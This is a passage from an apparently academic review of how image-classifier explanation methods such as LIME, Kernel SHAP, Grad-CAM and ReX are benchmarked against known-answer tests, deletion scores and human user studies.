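A simpler design fixes the right answer in advance instead of measuring it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or in outline, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape's colour, size, angle and position were random, and all six classes shared the same backgrounds. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on new backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks relied only on the shapes, so a correct heat map should match the shape's pixels.

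High accuracy shows that the networks used the shapes, since the backgrounds carry no information about the class, but not that they used all of each shape. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but score badly. Parts of the background may also matter. To tell an outlined circle from a filled one, a network probably has to use the area inside the line, where the background shows through. If the answer key contains only the line, attribution to that area would count as an error.

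Domeniconi and colleagues ran LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and seven other methods on these images, mainly to find out which tests without a known answer agree with one that has it. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much of the class probability is lost when only the highlighted areas remain, agreed least with the known-answer test. They could even get a good score on it with a map that gave nearly every pixel the same value. ROAD, the deletion test that fills holes from the surrounding pixels, agreed considerably better, which is some evidence for its reliability to the extent that one accepts the known answers.

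A similar test uses mosaics of real photographs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the first two. The test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in pictures of that class. One of their examples combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which have similar coats, so a network could reasonably find evidence for one breed in a picture of the other. Another group makes this assumption hold by giving the network a separate output for each photograph, but this changes the classifier.

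### Photographs with one patch missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applied the approach of FunnyBirds to ImageNet. They couldn't redraw a photograph without, say, a bird's beak, so they blanked out patches instead. To make the networks familiar with blank patches, they divided each image into 16 squares and fine-tuned existing networks with one random square blanked in half of the training images. Because the square is chosen at random, its position can't reveal the class, whereas the positions of the removed pixels in ROAR can.

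Their measure, the in-domain single-deletion score or IDSDS, then takes three steps:

1. Blank each of the 16 squares in turn and record the fall in the logit of the correct class.
2. Add up the attributions inside each square.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists and average it over all test images.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. The table shows some of the 23 methods they tested. The 23 did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP. All but the top two explain a ResNet-50, and the last column gives scores from the same test without the extra training.

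| Method | IDSDS | Without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet's built-in explanation | 0.80 | – |
| B-cos network's built-in explanation | 0.31 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient, sign dropped | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The extra training changed which of the methods for ordinary networks scored best. Grad-CAM had a clear lead when blank squares were unfamiliar to the network and lost it when they were familiar, so some of its apparent accuracy came from the off-distribution images. Keeping the signs of the attributions also improved scores; Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline fell from 0.20 to 0.11 when Hesse and colleagues took absolute values. Changing the fill for the blank squares hardly affected the ranking, but even the best of these methods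 correlated only weakly with the measured effects.

RISE may have been at a disadvantage because it usually hides about half the image, whereas the extra training had accustomed the network only to images with one missing square. The images RISE altered were therefore still off-distribution for the network, even though the test images were not.

Like ROAR, IDSDS tests a retrained network rather than the one people use. The original and retrained versions of ResNet-50 were much alike, with probabilities for the correct class that differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.13 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But removing part of an image affected them differently, which matters for explanations by removal. When Hesse and colleagues blanked the most damaging square in each image, the original was right 42 per cent of the time and the retrained version 54 per cent. The ranking is therefore only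 a guide for someone explaining a classifier already in use, such as one in a hospital.

### Which networks are easier to explain

Because the score is a rank correlation, researchers can use it to compare networks as well as methods. Hesse and colleagues found that most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper, from 18 layers to 152, and as their layers became wider. Removing the constant terms and the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, raised the scores. Across all the networks, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores.

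Explaining the logit instead of the probability also improved most scores, as expected in a test that measures changes in the logit. BagNet's high score also reflects how the test works. The network classifies 33-pixel-wide patches of the picture separately and adds up the results. The patches hardly interact, so removing one changes the total by about that patch's share. The score therefore partly measures how close a network comes to adding up its evidence, and a network that combines evidence in more complicated ways will score lower even if the attribution method explains it correctly.

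### Results from August 2026

*DECAF* (You, 2026) tests a newer set of methods on both benchmarks with ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The paper's own method, also called DECAF, gradually reveals two versions of an image, one with a region altered, and tracks the difference between their class scores. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the three networks.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet, IDSDS |
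|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| RISE, 512 masks | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Kernel SHAP, 512 samples | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The FunnyBirds column is not comparable with the 2023 results because you replaced the parts with background texture or colours from the surrounding pixels, instead of redrawing the birds without them. This tests whether an attribution also predicts the effect of a different kind of removal, but it loses the clean images the dataset was designed to provide.

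Kernel SHAP came first on ImageNet but was about level with RISE on FunnyBirds. You lists it separately from the other methods because on ImageNet it blanks the same squares as the test does, which gives it an unfair advantage. This precaution is reasonable, but DECAF uses the same deletions on ImageNet and You does not list it separately. Of these two methods, Kernel SHAP ranked higher. For Integrated Gradients, the random baseline did better than the zero baseline on photographs and worse on cartoon birds, so neither benchmark shows which baseline is better in general.

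You's results also help explain the low scores of vision transformers. On all 50,000 ImageNet test images, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.40 for VGG-16, 0.19 for ResNet-50 and 0.12 for the transformer. You also ranked the squares by the size of their measured effect, ignoring its direction. This ranking had a correlation with the true one of 0.67 for VGG-16, but only 0.06 for the transformer. Blanking a square must therefore have raised the transformer's class score nearly as often as it lowered it. A map that correctly showed the most influential squares, but not the direction of their influence, would score close to zero on this test.

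### When parts work together

FunnyBirds' correctness score and IDSDS both take the effect of removing one part as the right answer, which is the quantity that occlusion measures. This can penalise a better explanation. Suppose that region D adds a little to the toy classifier's output, so that

*f* = *c* + *ab* − *abc* + 0.1*d*.

Hiding A, B or C alone still changes nothing, while hiding D lowers the output by 0.1, so D ranks first in a single-deletion test and the other three tie at zero. The Shapley values are ⅙ for A and B, ⅔ for C and 0.1 for D, so C ranks first and D last. Their rank correlation with the deletion scores, the supposed right answer, is −0.82, although D accounts for only a small fraction of the output.

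A similar effect appears in photographs. One test used PartImageNet, a set of photographs with each object's parts outlined, to compare several methods' scores with the effect of removing each part. LIME, using these parts as its regions, and occlusion both reached a correlation of 0.48, while exact Shapley values reached 0.43. The Shapley values scored lower because they take combinations of parts into account and the test does not, so the gap is not evidence that they describe the network less well.

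Hesse and colleagues defend deleting one part at a time by arguing that any explanation has to simplify the network, and that an attribution map gives only one number per region. That argument is fair for heat maps, but it does not cover sufficient pixel sets. FunnyBirds could support a stricter test, because a bird's five removable parts can be shown or hidden in only 32 ways, and the training images included birds with any number of parts missing. Researchers could run the network on all 32 combinations, calculate the exact Shapley values and every minimal sufficient set of parts, and score each explanation against the definition it is supposed to satisfy.

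## Direct comparisons of attribution and causal explanations

Few experiments have run attribution methods and causal explanations on the same images and networks. In the largest, Chockler and colleagues compared their own tool, ReX, with eight attribution methods on three networks (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNext-Large). They used three standard image collections, ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD, and a fourth set they made themselves. VOC2012 and ECSSD include outlines that people drew around the objects. The fourth set, "Photobombing", consists of ImageNet photographs with black patches added where they did not change the network's answer.

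### How much of the image each method needed

The other methods return heat maps rather than sets of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied the last step of ReX to every map, revealing pixels in order of their scores until the network returned the original class. The table gives the average percentage of each ImageNet image that was visible at that point. NoiseTunnel averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels.

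| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5 | 39.0 | 11.2 |
| LRP | 27.5 | – | – |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6 | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX had the smallest average in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. It took about six seconds per image, including extraction. RISE took about ten seconds to produce a map. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly, and extraction brought its total to about four seconds.

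The test is close to what ReX is designed to do, because ReX builds its map by searching for small visible regions that keep the class, and the test measures how small such a region is. The test also favours maps with fine detail. LIME, for example, gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so the extraction has to reveal those pixels in an arbitrary order.

A map can be exactly right by its own definition and still do badly. Suppose that an image has five regions and that a classifier outputs 1 if A and B are both visible, or if C is visible together with D or E. The Shapley values are 0.37 for C, 0.20 each for A and B, and 0.12 each for D and E. Revealing the regions in that order gives C, then A, then B, and only then does the output become 1. The extracted set has three regions, although two would be enough. (Exact sufficient responsibility would not reliably do better, because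 it gives all five regions a score of ½.)

The test measures how quickly a ranking leads to a sufficient set, which a user might want to know. It is weaker evidence that one map describes the network more faithfully than another.

### What the defaults did to Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP's 66.9 per cent is probably weak evidence about Shapley values. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, and took all the competing tools except RISE from the Captum library. Captum's documentation gives *kernel shap* a default of 25 samples and no feature mask. Without a mask, Captum treats every number in the input as a separate feature, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. The documentation recommends grouping these into a small number of features, such as superpixels. Without grouping, the regression would need at least 150,529 samples to determine the features'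 scores, far more than the default 25.

Kernel SHAP's published results look like those of a random pixel order. When pixels are deleted at random, those that remain are also a random selection, so the deletion curve is the insertion curve in reverse and the areas under the two curves are equal. Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion scores differ by no more than 0.01 in any of the 12 combinations. The share of its extracted pixels that fell inside the hand-drawn outlines varied between networks only from 16 to 17 per cent on VOC2012 and from 24 to 25 per cent on ECSSD, which is probably just the share of the image that the objects cover.

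Chockler and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP is poorly suited to images. A fairer test would give it about 50 regions and several thousand samples. When Pihlgren and Främling used roughly that setup, the scoring rules of LIME, SHAP and RISE gave similar results, so Kernel SHAP might well have come close to LIME here. Captum's default of only five random draws may also have worsened GradientSHAP's results.

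Grad-CAM's result on the vision transformer is also suspicious. Grad-CAM needed more of the image than Kernel SHAP's apparently random order did, which suggests that something was wrong with the set-up. Grad-CAM relies on a network's last convolutional layer, and a transformer has no direct equivalent. On the two convolutional networks, where Grad-CAM worked normally, ReX needed only slightly less of the image than Grad-CAM did (3.3 against 4.9 per cent on one, and 2.9 against 3.4 per cent on the other).

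### Where ReX led and where it did not

The Photobombing pictures provide better evidence for ReX. With ResNet-50, 97 per cent of the average ReX set lay outside the black patch, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other methods. Kernel SHAP scored 92 per cent, so if its order was random, the patches covered about 8 per cent of the image. The remaining methods would then have included more of the patch than a random selection, perhaps because the patches often lay across the object and these methods' maps highlighted the whole area. Leaving the patch out is an advantage, because a black patch is unlikely to contain evidence for "bus" or "starfish".

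The comparison with the outlines gave less consistent results. On VOC2012 with ResNet-50, 64 per cent of ReX's set fell inside the outline, about twice the share for any other method. On ECSSD, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX, with 67 and 65 per cent compared with 62. Agreement with an outline measures only an explanation's plausibility.

The next table gives insertion and deletion scores for ImageNet. Chockler and colleagues divided each curve by the network's confidence on the complete image, so a score can exceed 1 if the network is more confident on part of the image than on the whole.

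| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | Transformer, insertion | Transformer, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

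ReX had the highest insertion score in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. LIME had the highest in the other five, including all four datasets with the vision transformer. LIME could score higher there even though ReX found smaller sets, because the size test stops as soon as the class ranks first, while the insertion score covers the whole curve. In those five combinations, ReX's pixel order apparently brought the class into first place sooner, but LIME's produced higher confidence over the rest of the curve.

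ReX never had the lowest deletion score. GradientSHAP had it in 11 combinations and NoiseTunnel in the other.

### Does a high deletion score matter?

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion scores should not count against ReX. They say a low score is desirable only if the image contains a single explanation. In their example, a photograph of a starfish, ReX's map had four separate peaks, each with its own sufficient set of pixels. The insertion score was excellent, at 0.97, but the deletion score was 0.32, because the network kept predicting the same class until deletion had damaged all four areas. A photograph of a bison with one peak had a deletion score of 0.1. They conclude that the deletion score reflects how the network responds to a particular kind of image more than the quality of the explanation.

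Redundant evidence makes the class harder to remove, whichever map sets the order of removal. This explains why the starfish scored worse than the bison, but not why ReX scored worse than GradientSHAP on the same photographs.

The second part of their argument deals with this better. They say that to get a low score on an image with several explanations, a method must delete pixels almost at random after the first explanation, so that it breaks up the others. Kernel SHAP's results support this. Its apparently random order had a deletion score of 0.26 on ResNet-50, better than ReX, LIME, RISE or Grad-CAM. A measure that ranks an apparently random order above four informative maps is a poor guide to faithfulness. The order probably scores well because scattered holes disrupt the network even when most of the object is still visible.

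Even without this problem, deletion would not test sufficiency. The quickest way to remove a class is to delete a crucial part of every sufficient set, while the quickest way to restore it is to complete one of them, so a ranking that works well for one may work badly for the other. ReX's high deletion scores are therefore not evidence against its sufficient sets, but they are a reason not to interpret its map as showing which pixels are necessary. Insertion scores also require caution, since Zhang and McMillan obtained very high ones with maps that made the network reach its answer in a different way.

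### Brain scans and mammograms

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) used MRI scans of brain cancer to compare Grad-CAM, which needs access to a network's layers, with several methods that need only the network's outputs. They found most of the output-only methods unsuitable for medical images, but ReX performed as well as Grad-CAM. According to Chockler and colleagues, LIME did badly because its segmentation algorithm, which ReX does not use, divided the scans into regions with no medical meaning.

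That explanation is plausible, given how much the choice of regions mattered on scanned documents. It also suggests that part of LIME's failure may lie in its default segmentation, which a user can replace. ReX's developers also took part in this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. If Grad-CAM does equally well in a fraction of the time, a hospital with full access to its neural network has little reason to prefer ReX, but a hospital that has bought a proprietary system may be unable to run Grad-CAM.

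Attribution methods can also disagree strongly with each other on medical images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan applied LIME, RISE and SHAP to a network that classified mammograms as benign or malignant with 96 per cent accuracy. On 56 test images, any two methods shared on average only 20 to 30 per cent of their most important pixels, and all three shared under 10 per cent. All three sometimes highlighted the black background outside the breast. Rafferty and colleagues count this as a failure, but the highlighting could be accurate if the network responds to the outline of the breast. They tested no causal method, so the study does not show whether one would have done better.

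### Latent factors against heat maps

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their latent factors with LIME, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and L2X. The classifier was a small convolutional network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6 per cent accuracy. They explained two images, the first 3 and the first 8 in their validation set, and compared the results by eye.

The heat maps and masks marked parts of the digits. The latent factors produced rows of altered digits. In these rows, the loops that decided the classification changed separately from the digits' rotation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that heat maps cannot separate changes in the loops from changes in rotation.

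Most of the settings were reasonable. LIME used 10,000 samples, ten times the default, and the standard kernel width of 0.25. DeepSHAP averaged over 1,000 training images, and Integrated Gradients used 50 steps from a black baseline. LIME's segmentation was more questionable. The paper used quickshift with the colour weight set to 0 because the digits are grey, but this also made the algorithm ignore brightness. It therefore grouped pixels by position alone, and its superpixels could not follow the strokes.

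Better superpixels would have improved LIME's map, but the map still could not have separated the loops from the rotation. The two examples illustrate this limitation, but they don't show how often it would mislead someone, or that the latent factors more accurately describe what the network computes.

### When the same region matters for different reasons

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied a network that classifies face photographs, with separate outputs for 40 attributes, including "pointy nose" and "big nose". They made attribution maps of an example face for both outputs, using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. All the maps highlighted the nose, and the maps for the two attributes were nearly identical.

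Their own method distinguished the two outputs. It encodes a face with an autoencoder, moves the code in the direction that lowers the first classifier's output, usually until that output has fallen by 0.6, and decodes the altered face. It then runs the second classifier on that face and calculates

relative change = change in the second output / change in the first output.

A relative change near 1 means the two outputs fall together, and a negative value means one rises as the other falls. Averaged over held-out photographs, the relative change was −0.86 when the program lowered "pointy nose" and measured "big nose", and −0.42 when it lowered "big nose" and measured "pointy nose". The two classifiers responded to the nose in largely opposite ways.

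Some of the similarity between the maps may come from displaying them without signs. If one classifier outputs *f* and another outputs 1 − *f*, each Shapley value for the second is the negative of the corresponding value for the first, so their maps look identical when the signs are dropped. Signed maps might have distinguished the two nose classifiers, though they still could not have shown that one responded to a pointed shape. The two classifiers also share every layer except the last, which makes similar maps more likely.

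The altered faces also have weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues warn that the autoencoder may be unable to change some features, so the method would miss them. The outputs of two classifiers can also change together because both rely on the same misleading cue, and a classifier named "arched eyebrows" may not be responding to eyebrows.

Penzel and Denzler's cat and dog images provide a stricter test, because they knew roughly what each network had learned. The network trained on dark cats and pale dogs correctly classified 94 per cent of test images that followed this pattern and 46 per cent of those that reversed it. The network with the opposite bias showed a similar drop, while the unbiased network stayed near 90 per cent on both.

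For a pale dog, the most important area in the maps was often the head. LIME and Kernel SHAP showed whether the head counted towards "cat" or "dog", and were correct for the biased networks. But the maps did not show whether the reason was the shape of the head, the ears or the colour of the fur, and LIME's map for the unbiased network was not clearly different from those for the biased ones. Gradually changing the fur colour showed that the two biased networks relied on it, since only their predictions reversed.

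This comparison was also slightly unfair to Kernel SHAP. Penzel and Denzler divided the image into 100 superpixels and otherwise kept Captum's defaults, so the regression probably estimated 100 scores from only 25 samples. More samples would have made the map more accurate, but it would still have scored superpixels rather than fur colour.

### Whether attribution is already causal

Penzel and Denzler describe existing local methods as concerned with associations in the abstract of their preprint, but later class methods that alter pixels as interventional. The later description is right for LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP as normally run on images.

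LIME is in effect a randomised experiment. The program decides by coin flip whether each region is visible, so no other cause can influence the choice. With a very wide kernel, the score of region *j* converges to

E[*f* | do(*z*ⱼ = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*z*ⱼ = 0)],

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. This has the same form as Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect, with "region *j* is visible" in place of the concept.

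SHAP is an exception if one follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition, in which *F*(*S*) is the expected output given the visible features. Take again the classifier that returns 1 for horizontal bars and ignores colour, with 90 per cent of horizontal bars and 10 per cent of vertical bars red. For a red horizontal bar, the expected output is 0.5 if nothing is known, 0.9 if only the colour is known, and 1 if the orientation is known. The Shapley value of the colour is

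½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2,

although repainting a bar never changes the output. If one instead replaces the hidden features independently of the visible ones, knowing the colour leaves the expected output at 0.5 and its Shapley value is 0. The usual image software does something closer to this, because it fills hidden regions with a fixed baseline. The simplification that Lundberg and Lee adopted for convenience is what makes the scores causal.

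The contrast between attribution and causal explanation therefore lies mainly in which variables a method changes and what it does with the resulting outputs.

| What changes | Effects summarised as a score | Tested for keeping or changing the class |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels or regions | LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE | ReX |
| Concepts, properties or latent factors | Causal concept effect, information flow, property gradient | StylEx's combined edits |

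The choice of variables can matter more than whether there is an intervention. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known bias by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". When they lowered the classifier's output by changing the autoencoder's code, the eyebrows in the face changed too, which revealed the bias. The relative change for "arched eyebrows" was 0.97, compared with 0.01 for the original smile classifier. They then searched for a small change to the pixels themselves that would lower the output for "smiling". The change they found added small swirls to the face and left the output for "arched eyebrows" unchanged, so this second intervention on the input did not reveal the bias.

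The best argument for sufficient sets is that anyone can check them. If ReX returns the rear tyre of a bus, running the network once with the rest of the image masked shows whether the tyre is enough for the classification. Chockler and colleagues stress that ReX makes this check on the network itself, whereas LIME's scores come from a surrogate model that may fit the network badly. Sufficient sets also show alternatives, such as {C} and {A, B}, that an average hides.

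Averaging reduces the effect of a single strange response. Suppose the toy classifier also returned 1 when D, the patch of sky, was the only visible region, because the masked image happened to look like something else. {D} would then be a minimal sufficient set, and D's sufficient responsibility would rise from 0 to 1, the same as C's. With a very wide kernel, LIME would give D a score of ⅛ and C ⅝. {D} would indeed be sufficient for the altered classifier, but the LIME scores would be a better guide to what the classifier uses in ordinary pictures. Averages also show evidence against a class, which a set of sufficient pixels leaves out.

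For someone checking a classifier, the choice of variables probably matters more than the choice between averaging and sufficiency. Neither LIME nor ReX can separate fur colour from the shape of a head by hiding pixels. Methods that edit a property can separate them if the edit is clean, but Penzel and Denzler's method works only for a property that the user has thought of, though a heat map can suggest one. Penzel and Denzler also made maps of the dog after darkening its fur, and the head now counted towards the opposite class. Comparing the maps from before and after the edit showed the role of colour much more clearly than either map alone.

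## Studies of whether explanations help people

Penzel and Denzler could interpret their maps of the darkened dog because they knew how they had trained the networks. Ordinary users don't know this. Automatic scores such as the deletion score don't measure what users learn from a map, so researchers have to give people a task to find out.

Studies of whether explanations help people usually use one of two designs. In a prediction study, participants see some images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on new images. This tests whether they have learned a rule that they can apply to images they haven't seen. In a fault-finding study, the experimenters plant a fault in the classifier, such as reliance on a hospital's tag in X-rays, and see whether participants discover it. Poor results in either design do not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because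 it may be faithful but too hard to understand.

### Predicting the classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested how well 1,150 people recruited online could predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Some saw no explanations, some saw maps from one of six attribution methods, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually, made without the classifier. The new images came without maps, since a map might give away the answer.

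One of the three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, another used two families of leaves that amateurs find hard to tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for five of the six methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image.

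| Participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, and nothing helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that the classifier uses the background is enough to predict its answer when the backgrounds are snow and grass, but knowing that it uses the ears is not enough when the two kinds of fox have similar ears. Colin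 and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. Their explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and ResNet-50's mistakes about foxes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

In the same study, methods with better deletion scores were also no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less so. This is a good reason not to use deletion scores to predict usefulness, but it does not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion score is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. The study did not include LIME, SHAP or RISE.

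### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

Users often have the narrower task of deciding whether a particular prediction is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people. Each judged 30 of ResNet-34's predictions, shown with the model's confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Fong and colleagues' fixed-area masks, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a map from a separate network that finds the main object in a photograph independently of ResNet-34.

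On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and heat maps raised that by up to four percentage points. All three kinds of heat map helped, including the one made without the classifier, ResNet-34. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from pointing out the object, which requires no information about what the classifier computed. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, participants with heat maps did worse than the program.

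Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero otherwise. These scores measure plausibility, so the correlations provide little evidence about whether faithful maps help. The comparison used only photographs that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, so it could not show whether a well-placed map helps people notice mistakes.

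### Why a convincing map can raise trust in a wrong prediction

An attribution method normally explains the predicted class, even when the prediction is wrong. If a network misclassifies one species of bird as another, the map shows the evidence for the wrong species, which is probably still on the bird. A user who checks only that the map highlights the bird will be satisfied, although the map for the correct species might have highlighted the same area. Even a perfectly faithful map can therefore fail to alert the user to the error. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a related confirmation bias, in which people accept a map as correct because it highlights what they would have used themselves.

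*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of trust as part of 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of the predictions that participants accept will be right.

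Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to the explanations, but they had no group without explanations, and participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues included a group that saw only the model's confidence. They used photographs of dogs with slight alterations that made ResNet-34 misclassify every one, and people who saw an explanation tended to accept more of the wrong labels than people who saw only the confidence. This is better evidence that explanations themselves can cause over-trust, at least when the user doesn't know enough to check the label.

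Showing explanations for several classes at once might help, since users can then compare them. In another of Kim and colleagues' tasks, participants saw four unnamed classes, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was correct. When it was wrong, which is when users most need help, they were right only 26.4 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

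Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses. They rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

The wolf and husky classifier is a favourable case for explanations, because snow is easy to recognise as a possible fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained networks on images in which one class was correlated with a planted signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more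 than 85 per cent of the time.

In a user study, 200 people judged networks that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals, then asked everyone how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

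| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made participants hesitate, but not enough to reject it. Unwarned participants who saw either explanation gave the faulty network a lower median rating than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods is effective without a warning is therefore slightly too strong.

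Whether participants recommend a network is also an indirect measure of whether they noticed a fault in it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may also have noticed the signal but not considered it a problem.

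The maps themselves partly explain the poor results. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so a user who looks only at ordinary images will never see it highlighted. Even when the tag is present, the map may mislead. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not, so a suspicious user would have seen much the same map for a faulty network and a normal one. With a blurred background in place of the tag, the score for faulty networks was only 0.31. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it can test for a tag only after someone has thought of it and collected examples.

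*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown faults. It proposes a way to score explanation methods, but a person may still not notice the necessary information even when a method provides it. The method's settings also matter. For example, superpixels hid the identification codes on scanned documents.

### People and causal explanations

*Explaining in Style* tested whether people could recognise the attributes that StylEx changes. Participants watched animations of two attributes and picked the one that matched an example. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time for the classifier of cats and dogs, compared with 65 per cent for attributes from an earlier method. In a second test, every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the top attribute for a classifier of perceived age.

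These results show that people can easily see and name the changes, but not that they can use them to predict what the classifier will do. Attributes that people recognise can also have little effect on the classifier. For plant leaves, participants recognised the earlier method's attributes 91 per cent of the time, almost as often as StylEx's, but changing those attributes reversed the classification of only 15 per cent of images, far fewer than with StylEx.

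*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) used people to build explanations but did not test whether the finished explanations helped anyone. Fifty-eight crowd workers named the objects, colours and shapes in the patches that SmoothGrad highlighted, and a causal analysis of their labels estimated how much each concept affected the classifier's output. Only one worker labelled each image, so it is unclear whether others would have described the patches the same way.

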